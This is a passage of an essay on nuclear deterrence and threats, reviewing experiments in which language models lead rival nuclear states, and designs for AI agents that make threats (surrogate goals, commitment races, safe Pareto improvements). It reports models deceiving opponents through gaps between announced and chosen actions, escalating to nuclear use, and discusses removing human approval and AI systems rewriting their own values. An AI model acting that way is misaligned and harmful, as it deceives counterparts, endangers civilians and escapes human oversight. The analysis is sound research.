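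If potential attackers expect a leader to want revenge, that could help explain how Bundy's existential deterrent might work without any declared policy. Nobody would have to form Kavka's paradoxical intention or build a machine that retaliates automatically. Suppose an attack causes a loss of 100 and retaliation adds 60. If fear of revenge keeps the chance of attack at 1 percent, and the leader has a 30 percent chance of retaliating in anger after an attack, the expected loss is 0.01 × (100 + 0.3 × 60) = 1.18, compared with 1.6 for a firm intention to retaliate.

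A threat of revenge is believable only when the anger behind it would be believable too. Richard Nixon wanted North Vietnam to think he was so obsessed with communism that he might do anything to end the war. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi note that this does not seem to have worked. They think threats of massive violence lack credibility when the act they are meant to deter does no real harm to the threatener, and North Vietnam had not attacked the United States itself.

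Anger is also hard to confine to the occasions when it is useful. People may seek revenge for humiliation or denied status as well as for an attack, and some apparently pre-emptive wars may be examples. If a vengeful temper adds even a 0.3 percent chance of a war with a loss of 160 units, the expected loss rises to 1.66, slightly more than with the firm intention. A leader who overestimates an enemy's hatred may miss a chance to compromise.

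A government that relies on the prospect of revenge to deter attack, without planning to take revenge, can truthfully say that it doesn't intend to massacre anyone. But it benefits from a vengefulness that it would condemn if anyone acted on it, and so has a reason not to correct that trait. McMahan would object to the risk of retaliation, and Kenny to the willingness to kill that the government is content to leave in place.

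*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* recommends that nuclear-armed states use training, better decision aids and institutional safeguards to correct for the urge to retaliate in anger. This would make the threat less credible, though perhaps not by enough to matter. If such measures halved the chance of angry retaliation from 30 to 15 percent, it would still be well above the 9 percent needed to deter the attacker in the game. But if the weapons had only an even chance of working, the chance of successful retaliation would fall to 7.5 percent, and the attacker would no longer be deterred.

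## Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. Researchers can put a model through the same crisis twenty times to see how often it carries out its threats, which they cannot do with a president. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed experiment of this kind. Payne, a defence scholar at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers.

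Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, but Beta had the larger army. The seven scenarios included a race for minerals, a test of an alliance and a crisis in which each side feared a first strike. Twelve games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the other nine could run for up to 40.

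On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do, often with a conditional threat, and privately chose an action that did not have to match the announcement. Payne (2026) reports in *Shall we play a game?* that the models used this freedom to try to deceive and intimidate their opponents.

The actions came from a ladder of 30 steps, adapted from one by Herman Kahn, that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received a description of each step but not its numerical value. The two sides' actions took effect at the same time, and the side that had chosen the higher step gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game. Any nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of an accident that raised it by one to three steps, and only the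 side that had the accident was told it was one.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. (The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for a milder step, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.) No model chose any of the eight steps that involved a concession.

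### How opponents responded

Payne counted how often an opponent de-escalated on the turn after a nuclear action or a threat.

| What the model did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear-level action, from signalling upwards | 268 | 25% |
| Tactical nuclear use or a higher step | 28 | 14% or 18% |
| Explicit threat of the form "if you do X, I will do Y" | 285 | 27% |

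The main text gives 18 percent for the second row, but the figure in an appendix is 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent. A fifth case would account for the difference.

Payne concludes that nuclear threats rarely deterred. The few that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. But the figures mostly measure what Schelling called compellence, because they count opponents that backed down from something they were already doing. An opponent that stuck to conventional weapons because it feared a nuclear reply would count as a failure. The figures also leave out any action that won the game, since no turn followed it. Payne does not say how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had made a nuclear move.

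GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 conditional threats, so the overall success rate mostly reflects its threats. In open-ended games, which had no deadline, it usually threatened more than it carried out. Opponents rated its resolve "highly credible" more often than either rival's, but they had learned to expect restraint, so they escalated. In terms of the two-move game, they had put the chance of retaliation below 1/11. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models.

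GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the eight games with a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in all of them and winning six. In one, Gemini noted GPT-5.2's pattern of "say-do" gaps and predicted a conventional offensive, but GPT-5.2 launched nuclear strikes that turn. Unfulfilled threats had made GPT-5.2 less believable, as strategists would expect, but Gemini was wrong to infer that it would never act.

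### Failed threats and attacks on cities

Payne does not report how often the models carried out threats that had failed. That would require checking whether each opponent did what the threat forbade and how the threatener responded. He did compare the models' announced intentions with their actions, which matched on 72 percent of turns for Claude, 75 percent for GPT-5.2 and 50 percent for Gemini, but most announcements were not conditional threats.

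The clearest example of an empty threat comes from a game about an alliance. GPT-5.2 warned that it would respond "with appropriate measures" if Claude advanced further or used nuclear weapons. On the same turn, Claude used a tactical nuclear weapon while GPT-5.2 only signaled, and GPT-5.2 lost the game. Its explanations in such games were about avoiding escalation, and in one it wrote that it would not "initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available".

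Models that escalated often gave reputation as the reason. Claude, playing itself, wrote that if it backed down "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". This is the argument about impressing the next attacker, but the game had no next attacker. The scenario included a warning to the declining power that backing down would bring challenges around the world, so Claude may just have been repeating its instructions.

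Three games included an attack on cities, and none of the attacks seems to have been a deliberate response to a failed threat. GPT-5.2 was responsible for two of them, both by accident. In one it had chosen a final warning, and the accident rule turned the warning into the attack it warned of. In the other it had chosen several tactical strikes, "explicitly avoiding population centers", and the rule raised them by three steps. (Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly state that GPT-5.2 chose to attack the cities.)

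Gemini itself chose to launch the third attack, on the fourth turn of the game about a feared first strike, to pre-empt its opponent. The opponent had announced a final nuclear warning three turns in a row, and Gemini thought the warnings were cover for preparing a real strike. Gemini had also read in the scenario that failing to strike first meant certain destruction. A threat of retaliation gives an attacker no reason to wait if waiting is as bad as war.

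Claude threatened enemy cities in 64 percent of its fourteen games and never attacked them. It wrote that such a threat "demonstrates our resolve without actually using strategic weapons". Fourteen games are too few to tell whether these threats were bluffs, as they appear to be. A model with a one in eleven chance of attacking cities in each game, the threshold in the two-move game, would attack no cities in fourteen games about 26 percent of the time.

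Gemini made the most explicit threat against civilians, promising a full launch against "Alpha's population centers" unless its opponent stopped. It made this threat on the last turn before a deadline, so it never had to decide whether to carry it out.

### What the rules rewarded

In an actual crisis, a threat works only if it influences the other side. In Payne's game, a threat against cities could gain territory whether or not the opponent believed it, because the scoring compared the two sides' steps on the escalation ladder. In Claude's game against itself, one copy was close to defeat on turn 5 but won on turn 7 by threatening cities while the other copy made a lesser nuclear threat.

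Payne limited this effect by making threats against cities count for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The rule was meant to stop players from winning games with easily made threats, but it also gave any player that wanted to rely on such threats a reason to want either side to use a nuclear weapon.

Deadlines removed another reason for restraint. On the last turn of the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind and used a tactical nuclear weapon. It acknowledged that Claude might retaliate but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". Claude had no later turn in which to retaliate. A player that cared only about winning had little to lose, and the game had no victims whose deaths would count against it.

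The prompts also encouraged role play. They described Beta's leader as unpredictable and inclined to take risks, so it is unsurprising that models playing Beta wrote about the value of being unpredictable. Payne answers that the models took both roles and still behaved differently from one another. That is good evidence that the prompts did not fully determine the models' behavior, but it doesn't show how any model would behave with a different prompt. He also acknowledges that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its choice.

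The unintended escalations in 86 percent of games were random events produced by the accident rule that Payne had built into the game. Some press coverage has misunderstood this. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, takes the escalations to mean that the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported. No model ever chose to tell its opponent that an escalation had been an accident, although the prompts had raised the possibility.

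### The same models under other rules

*Age of LLM* (2026) pits two language models against each other in a strategy game. In all 46 matches that ended with a nuclear launch, the losing model never launched. Launches were secret and took effect at the end of the turn, so the losing model had no information about the attack while it could still respond. The lack of retaliation therefore reflects the game's rules and is not evidence that the models refuse to take useless revenge.

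League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, let their AI players describe moves in their own words instead of picking from a list. Two nuclear powers with a border dispute avoided war when they set their own aims, and again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its terms. They ran each version only a few times and do not know whether the goal or the free choice of moves explains the difference from Payne's results.

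Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, removed the possibility of retaliation. Nine models advised a nuclear power on the last move of a contest with a rival that had only conventional forces. The prompt included the leaders' expectation that they would win but did not mention civilians. In one version the nuclear power was already certain to win, so a strike would kill people for almost no benefit. That version is closer to the position of a defender whose threat has failed than most of Payne's games are. In it, GPT-5.2 launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs, depending on the language, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

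When Claude's English reasoning in that version included moral words, it launched in 1 of 13 runs, compared with 11 of 17 when it did not. Touchent warns that this does not establish cause, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together. But telling Claude to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, cut launches from 93 to 37 percent. (The instruction to write out its reasoning in English had itself raised the rate from 40 to 93 percent.)

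In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for a single recommendation in each of 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the countries and wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers but threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

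GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments:

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state through up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a state through up to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one move against a rival that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five responses | Under 2% of answers |

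The rows measure different things, and a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one when answering a question. Even so, the results differ too much to support any general claim about how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons.

The gap between threatening and using nuclear weapons in the answers that Jensen and colleagues collected is consistent with what Claude did in Payne's games. In one example, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal. Gemini recommended a nuclear threat because it might stop the strikes without starting a nuclear war, but it did not have to say what the United States should do if the threat failed and the strikes continued.

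The answers also varied from run to run. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A single run is therefore weak evidence of what a model would do next time. An adversary might still fear this instability, since even a modest chance of retaliation can deter.

### Comparison with people

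In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most of the models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts, in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. That comparison did not include nuclear options. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies and the three that Payne used.

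Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues gave people the same choices as the models. Payne compares his results with the fact that no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but real leaders were not competing for territory under his scoring rules. The surveys that found low support for nuclear retaliation are not a fair comparison either, because they asked about different attacks. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise in which NATO defence attachés played five turns of an Arctic crisis against an AI-powered adversary. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then judged how plausible the adversary's escalation had been. Their judgements can show whether a model imitates a Russian leader convincingly, but not whether a Russian leader would do the same.

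Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing in War on the Rocks, think Payne's study offers little insight into nuclear conflicts that people control. They suggest that models escalate because their training texts contain much more about coercion and deterrence than about how crises calm down. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist at Princeton whom Jacobs quotes, suspects that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. If either explanation is right, the models are a poor guide to what a leader would do after losing several cities.

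The results bear more directly on governments that might take a model's advice. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use war games run by language models to inform planning or crisis response without a safety case that others can audit. One danger is that a model may both choose a player's moves and decide their outcomes. Payne avoided this with fixed scoring rules, though these were themselves biased towards escalation. For now, Matlin would use such games to look for failures in models that may influence real decisions. A useful test would be to tell a model that its threat had failed and that retaliation could save no one, then ask what it recommended.

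## Designing AI agents that do not carry out failed threats

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision, for instance by negotiating a contract or defending a computer network. Its developers can decide in advance what it should do once a threat it has made has failed.

The problem may be worse for software than for people. A British prime minister can hide what she wrote in her letter, but an opponent may be able to read an agent's code, or run a copy of it through many simulated crises and count how often it retaliates. An owner can also deploy an agent with instructions that nobody can change later. The agent will not reconsider a threat unless its designers build in that ability, and an opponent who reads the code will see that they did. A defender whose agent is fully readable therefore cannot deter an opponent with a threat while secretly planning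 not to carry it out.

Few agents are that readable today. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that letting agents read each other's code has yet to find practical applications. They also warn that an owner may claim to be running one kind of agent while running another.

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use". An agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. People might trust an agent with private information if it could prove that it would erase the information afterwards, which no human can credibly promise. But the same ability would help a hacker who has locked a victim's files, because the victim is more likely to pay if the hacker can prove that payment will unlock them.

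### Telling deterrence from extortion

It would be convenient to build agents that make and respect threats against wrongdoing but neither practise extortion nor give in to it. Such agents would need a way to tell these threats from extortion.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) describe a threat as announcing a harmful act that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in. In their example, Alice tells Bob's agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. This description helps separate threats from trade. A supplier who will sell to someone else unless Bob pays more is not threatening him in this sense, because selling elsewhere serves her own business.

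But the description also fits a government that threatens to destroy cities in reply to an attack, since after the attack it would have no other interest in destroying them. Extortion and deterrence differ in what the threatener is entitled to demand. Alice has no right to make Bob leave the market, but a country has a right not to be attacked. To tell them apart, an agent would need a theory of who is entitled to what, and the parties to a serious dispute usually disagree about that. If two countries claim the same desert, each will see its own threat as deterrence and the other's as extortion.

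A mistake could be harmful if the agent refuses all extortion. Hammond and colleagues compare this rule to refusing to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives now and save more later. Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $150 and the adverts would do him $400 of damage. Always refusing is then better than always giving in only if it deters more than 62.5 percent of the threats. In the two-move game, an attacker's agent with this rule might mistake the defender's threat for extortion and attack even though it was certain the defender would retaliate.

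### Six designs and the two-move game

The table applies several designs to the game between the attacker and the defender, and adds an agent that always retaliates for comparison. It assumes the attacker can read the defending agent's rules and believes them. The last column gives the loss the defender should expect after an attack, beyond the 100 units it has already lost.

| Design of the defending agent | What the attacker expects | Is the attacker deterred? | Expected added harm |
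|---|---|---|---|
| Never threatens | No retaliation | No | 0 |
| Threatens but always desists | No retaliation | No | 0 |
| Retaliates 10 percent of the time | 10% chance of retaliation | Yes | 6 |
| Needs approval from a human who would give it 20 percent of the time | 20% chance of retaliation | Yes | 12 |
| Blocks 80 percent of attacks | Probable failure | Yes, if failing costs the attacker more than 2.5 | 0 |
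| Retaliates against a surrogate goal | Certain loss of something its own agent values | Yes, if its agent has that goal | 0 |
| Always retaliates | Certain retaliation | Yes | 60 |

An agent that never threatens leaves the attacker free to take a gain of 10. That may be acceptable where courts, police or armed forces under human command provide protection. A rule against threats would still have to allow warnings, since telling an intruder that the police are on their way is useful to everyone.

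A promise never to threaten can be hard to believe. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to write respect for sovereignty into model specs, the documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. Patell and Guest point out that a government might break its promise once AI had made it much stronger, and that different people might be in charge by then. An AI agent's rule against threats has the same weakness, because the agent's owner can retrain it.

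An agent that makes threats but never carries them out is bluffing, and the bluff can work only while its code is secret. Each British prime minister writes new letters of last resort, but an owner may run a million copies of the same agent. Once someone discovers how one copy behaves, the threats made by all the others no longer deter.

Retaliating 10 percent of the time is just enough to deter, and it cuts the expected added harm from 60 to 6. But 10 percent is only slightly above the 1/11 threshold, which is a problem if the attacker has to estimate the rate by running copies of the agent. In 100 simulated crises, an agent with a true rate of 10 percent has about a 45 percent chance of retaliating nine times or fewer, which would make its rate appear to be below the threshold. Raising the true rate to 15 percent cuts the chance of this error to between 5 and 6 percent, and raises the expected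 added harm only from 6 to 9.

This design still faces the original problem whenever the random draw favours retaliation, just as a leader rolling a die would. If the designers let the agent reconsider at that point, an attacker who reads the code will see that the real chance of retaliation is zero. If they don't, they have built a doomsday machine that goes off after one failed threat in ten. Even a small probability leads to many retaliations when the agent has many copies. If the copies face 200 failed threats a year, they will retaliate about 20 times.

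Requiring human approval restores some of the uncertainty that readable code removes, because nobody can read the approver's mind. The agent then deters about as well as the person would alone. Anyone who wants a stronger deterrent therefore has a reason to remove the person, and Hammond and colleagues note that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Human approval can also fail to prevent mistakes. Hammond and colleagues describe how an American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system, but they trusted it.

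Blocking an attack avoids the difficulty because it benefits the agent at the time. Suppose the attacker gains 10 units from a successful attack and loses 3 from a failed one, and the agent blocks 80 percent of attacks. The attacker's expected payoff is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 3 = −0.4, so it should not attack. Threatening to seek compensation also avoids the difficulty, because the agent will still want the money after an attack and so has good reason to carry out the threat. If a court would make the attacker pay the agent 25 units half of the time, a successful attack has an expected payoff of 10 − 12.5 = −2.5.

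These designs seem best wherever they are available, which includes most of what commercial agents do. Hammond and colleagues recommend some of the measures that would make them work, such as identifiers for agents and rules about who is liable for the harm agents cause. Neither design is available against a large nuclear attack.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a harmless extra aim given to an agent so that others threaten that aim instead of what the agent's owners value. Baumann proposed this in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* and credits Caspar Oesterheld with first raising the idea in conversation. In Baumann's example, Alice wants above all to survive, and Bob might threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across. Bob can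 now threaten to make the sphere instead, and nobody dies if Alice refuses to pay and he makes it.

Suppose Alice threatens to run adverts that would cost her $100 and Bob $400 unless he leaves the market, which would gain her $150 and cost him the same amount. If Bob's agent gives in 70 percent of the time, Bob's expected loss is 0.7 × $150 + 0.3 × $400 = $225, and Alice's expected gain is 0.7 × $150 − 0.3 × $100 = $75. A surrogate goal would make the agent treat a threat by Alice to burn $100 of her own money exactly as it treats the threat of adverts. If she threatens to burn the money instead, her expected gain is still $75, but Bob's expected loss falls to $105 because burning it does not harm him.

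In the case of nuclear retaliation, the attacker would have to adopt the surrogate goal, because it is the target of the deterrent threat. Suppose a government lets an AI agent decide whether to attack, and the agent is designed to treat the loss of some worthless object as being as bad as a nuclear war. The defender can then threaten to destroy the object. The agent compares −100 for attacking with 0 for not attacking, as before, and does not attack. If it does attack, the defender destroys the object and avoids the 60-unit loss it would have suffered from killing foreign civilians.

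However, the government behind the agent would then gain 10 from an attack whatever the defender did, so it would be tempted to override the agent or secretly remove the goal. The arrangement deters only if the agent really makes the decision and the defender can verify that, which no nuclear power is likely to permit.

Baumann lists several conditions that also apply to less extreme cases:

- The threatener must believe that the agent has the goal.
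- The goal should not interfere with anything else the agent does, which is why he chose an object that never occurs naturally.
- Threatening the surrogate should be about as attractive as threatening the original goal. If it is less attractive, threateners may ignore it or punish the agent for adopting it, and if it is more attractive, the agent will face more threats.
- It should be difficult to threaten both goals with one act.

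Some of these conditions conflict. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people learn what an agent values largely by watching what it does. An agent that never uses any resources to prevent platinum spheres gives no sign that it cares about them. He suggests that designers might instead make an agent's goals transparent to everyone.

Private information can also defeat the scheme. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) sets out to model this problem. Suppose Alice secretly knows that she can run the adverts for $80. She now expects $81 from threatening adverts and $75 from threatening to burn money, so she chooses the adverts. Bob could make his agent give in to the burning threat 75 percent of the time, which would raise Alice's expected gain from it to $87.50 and lead her to choose it instead. His expected loss would be $112.50, a little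 more than $105 but still half of what it was originally.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have a reason to adopt another one, because once it truly cares about platinum spheres, it will want to protect them too. Baumann answers that the agent could commit not to change its values again, and that an updateless agent would not need to change them at all, because it could follow the policy of taking such threats seriously.

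### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models the surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys an entry in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn its own money instead. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, which the model was supposed to ignore.

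The experiment compared explaining the goal in the prompt with two main alternatives. One was fine-tuning, which means further training on examples. The other split the task into three prompts. The model first checked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version without seeing the original. The researchers separated the last step partly because a model might be less likely to give in if its prompt showed that the threat was harmless.

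Fine-tuning came closest to matching the models' responses to ordinary threats. The three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt was far worse. The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 further scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the fine-tuned models.

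These results show that a surrogate goal is technically feasible in a simple setting. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. Some at first refused every threat, and others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the prompts to get sensible behaviour to copy. More importantly, the experiment had no threatener, so it tested whether an agent would treat the surrogate threat like the real one but not whether anyone would choose to make the surrogate threat.

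### Racing to commit first

Surrogate goals take the threatener's demands as given. But agents that can bind themselves may also compete to make demands before anyone else does. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describe two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send its army to demand the desert or use the army only to defend its own territory. The payoffs are:

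| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose each country has an agent that can lock in a demand. If only Aliceland's agent does so, Bobbesia's will see this and refrain, so Aliceland gets 2. If both rush to commit, let *c* be the chance that each locks in its demand before seeing the other's, which means war. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first. The expected payoff from rushing when the other side also rushes is

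−3*c* + (1 − *c*) × ½ × 2 = 1 − 4*c*,

while waiting brings 0. Rushing is therefore better whatever the other side does, as long as *c* is below 25 percent. If *c* is 20 percent, both countries expect 0.2, although each would have had 1 if neither had rushed.

Hammond and colleagues call this a commitment race, following Daniel Kokotajlo. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives a similar example in its research agenda. Two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of some resource. Checking the other's commitment takes time, so both commitments are made before either system learns of the other's. They could agree in advance to withdraw incompatible demands, but each may fear that the other would exploit this by asking for more.

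A race to commit first is dangerous even if no two commitments conflict, because the side that commits earliest has had the least time to think. Building Kahn's two doomsday machines, each programmed to punish the other side for building one, would be a race of this kind.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to a game safe if it leaves every player at least as well off, whatever their representatives would have done in the original game. The players therefore do not have to predict who would have won or agree on what would be fair.

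In one solution to the desert dispute, each country tells its representative to leave the army at home. The representative may demand the desert by sending only the country's leader, or make no demand. Each country also tells its representative to treat conflicting demands as worth −3, the same as a war, even though each country actually gets 1 when two leaders without armies make conflicting demands.

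The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. Suppose each would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, which is the symmetric equilibrium. War would have broken out one time in sixteen, and each country's expected payoff would have been 0.75. Under the new instructions it is 1, because the only change is that a harmless quarrel replaces the war.

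The instructions must be conditional on each other, because if Bobbesia secretly sends its army against an unarmed Aliceland, Bobbesia gets 5 and Aliceland gets −5. The argument also assumes that representatives play games with the same structure in the same way. This seems reasonable for simple programs, but a sophisticated agent might notice that the war is imaginary and demand the desert every time. Oesterheld and colleagues had the same worry about their language models.

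DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define safe Pareto improvements more generally. Let **p** be the list of programs that the players would have used, and let *f* change it into a new list. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if every player does at least as well under *f*(**p**) as under **p**, for every possible **p**, and some player does better for some **p**. They construct such changes through what they call renegotiation, in which the agents bargain as they would have anyway but replace a conflict with an outcome that is better for each of them.

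The Center on Long-Term Risk illustrates renegotiation with two agents bargaining over the values of a powerful successor. One demands half, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. With renegotiation, they make the same demands, but if the talks fail they struggle for control without using the device. Alternatively, they could agree to accept the result of a simulated war. Either way, they decide beforehand what they will do instead of carrying out the threat.

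The effect on deterrence is less clear. In the two-move game, a reply that was milder for both the attacker and the defender might no longer deter. If it left the attacker with a loss of 5 instead of 100, the chance of retaliation would have to be above two thirds, rather than 1/11, to deter an attack. By definition, renegotiation requires that the players would otherwise have made the same choices, but an attacker who expects a milder penalty may choose differently.

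The center's agenda treats this problem as moral hazard. An agent that would have asked for 50 percent may ask for 60 percent because it expects any conflict to do little damage. If its opponent then refuses to renegotiate, their demands may lead to a real conflict that the lower demand would have avoided. The agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues found conditions under which each agent would prefer to take part and would end up no worse off than if it had conceded everything. But those conditions include assumptions about what agents believe and how well they can verify what another program would have done in other circumstances. The agenda also says that one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it always offers a fallback, which invites exploitation.

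Some improvements may need less inspection. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that others can check afterwards from what happened. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. Anyone can see whether an agent has used a weapon that it promised to give up. A promise to retaliate 10 percent of the time is much harder to check, because a single act of restraint is consistent with almost any rate.

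Ordinary safety rules could make these arrangements impossible. The center imagines developers who forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve the change, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal. The center suggests an exception for that case. But letting a system rewrite its own values when it cannot reach anyone is also dangerous, since the system might be wrong about whether anyone is left.

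### The case for agents that punish

Some people will think that avoiding punishment favours wrongdoers. An agent that never carries out its threats invites attack, and automated attackers could find and exploit every copy of it. Baumann accepts that caring about punishing extortionists for its own sake might be a valuable defence. An agent that cared about this would make threats that always deterred rational attackers who predicted it perfectly.

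Some attackers will misread the agent's code or won't care what it says. Suppose 2 percent of potential attackers strike whatever the agent would do, and the rest attack only if they expect to gain. If the agent always desists, all of them attack, and it loses 100 units each time. An agent that always retaliates loses an expected 0.02 × 160 = 3.2 units per potential attacker, while one that retaliates 10 percent of the time loses only 0.02 × 106 = 2.12. So in this game the argument for punishment supports punishing rarely. It supports more frequent retaliation when attackers have more to gain. With a prize of 50, the threshold is one third, and retaliation would add an expected 20 units of harm per attack.

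Software that runs as many copies may have a stronger reputational reason to retaliate than a government has, but only if attackers cannot read its code. They would then have to judge how the other copies will behave from what one copy does. If retaliating once lowered the chance of an attack on each of 100 other copies from 2 to 1 percent, it would prevent one attack on average, avoiding 100 units of harm while causing 60. Attackers who can read the code already know what the other copies will do, so they learn nothing from the retaliation.

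Outsiders who can read an agent's rule for punishment can also abuse it. An attacker can see what would provoke the agent and do slightly less. A third party can fake the provocation to make the agent punish someone innocent. Two punishing agents may each treat the other's response as a new offence. Hammond and colleagues warn that commitments set off by a few agents could cascade through a large network. Designers can reduce these dangers by making the trigger less predictable or adding human review, but both changes make it harder for an honest opponent to know what will be punished.

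The moral objections to building a doomsday machine also apply to an agent that would kill innocent people one time in ten, though McMahan might accept such an agent if every other design left people in much greater danger. The objections do not apply when the penalty is a fine or a blocked account that affects only the offender, so a designer can let the agent carry out threats of that kind.
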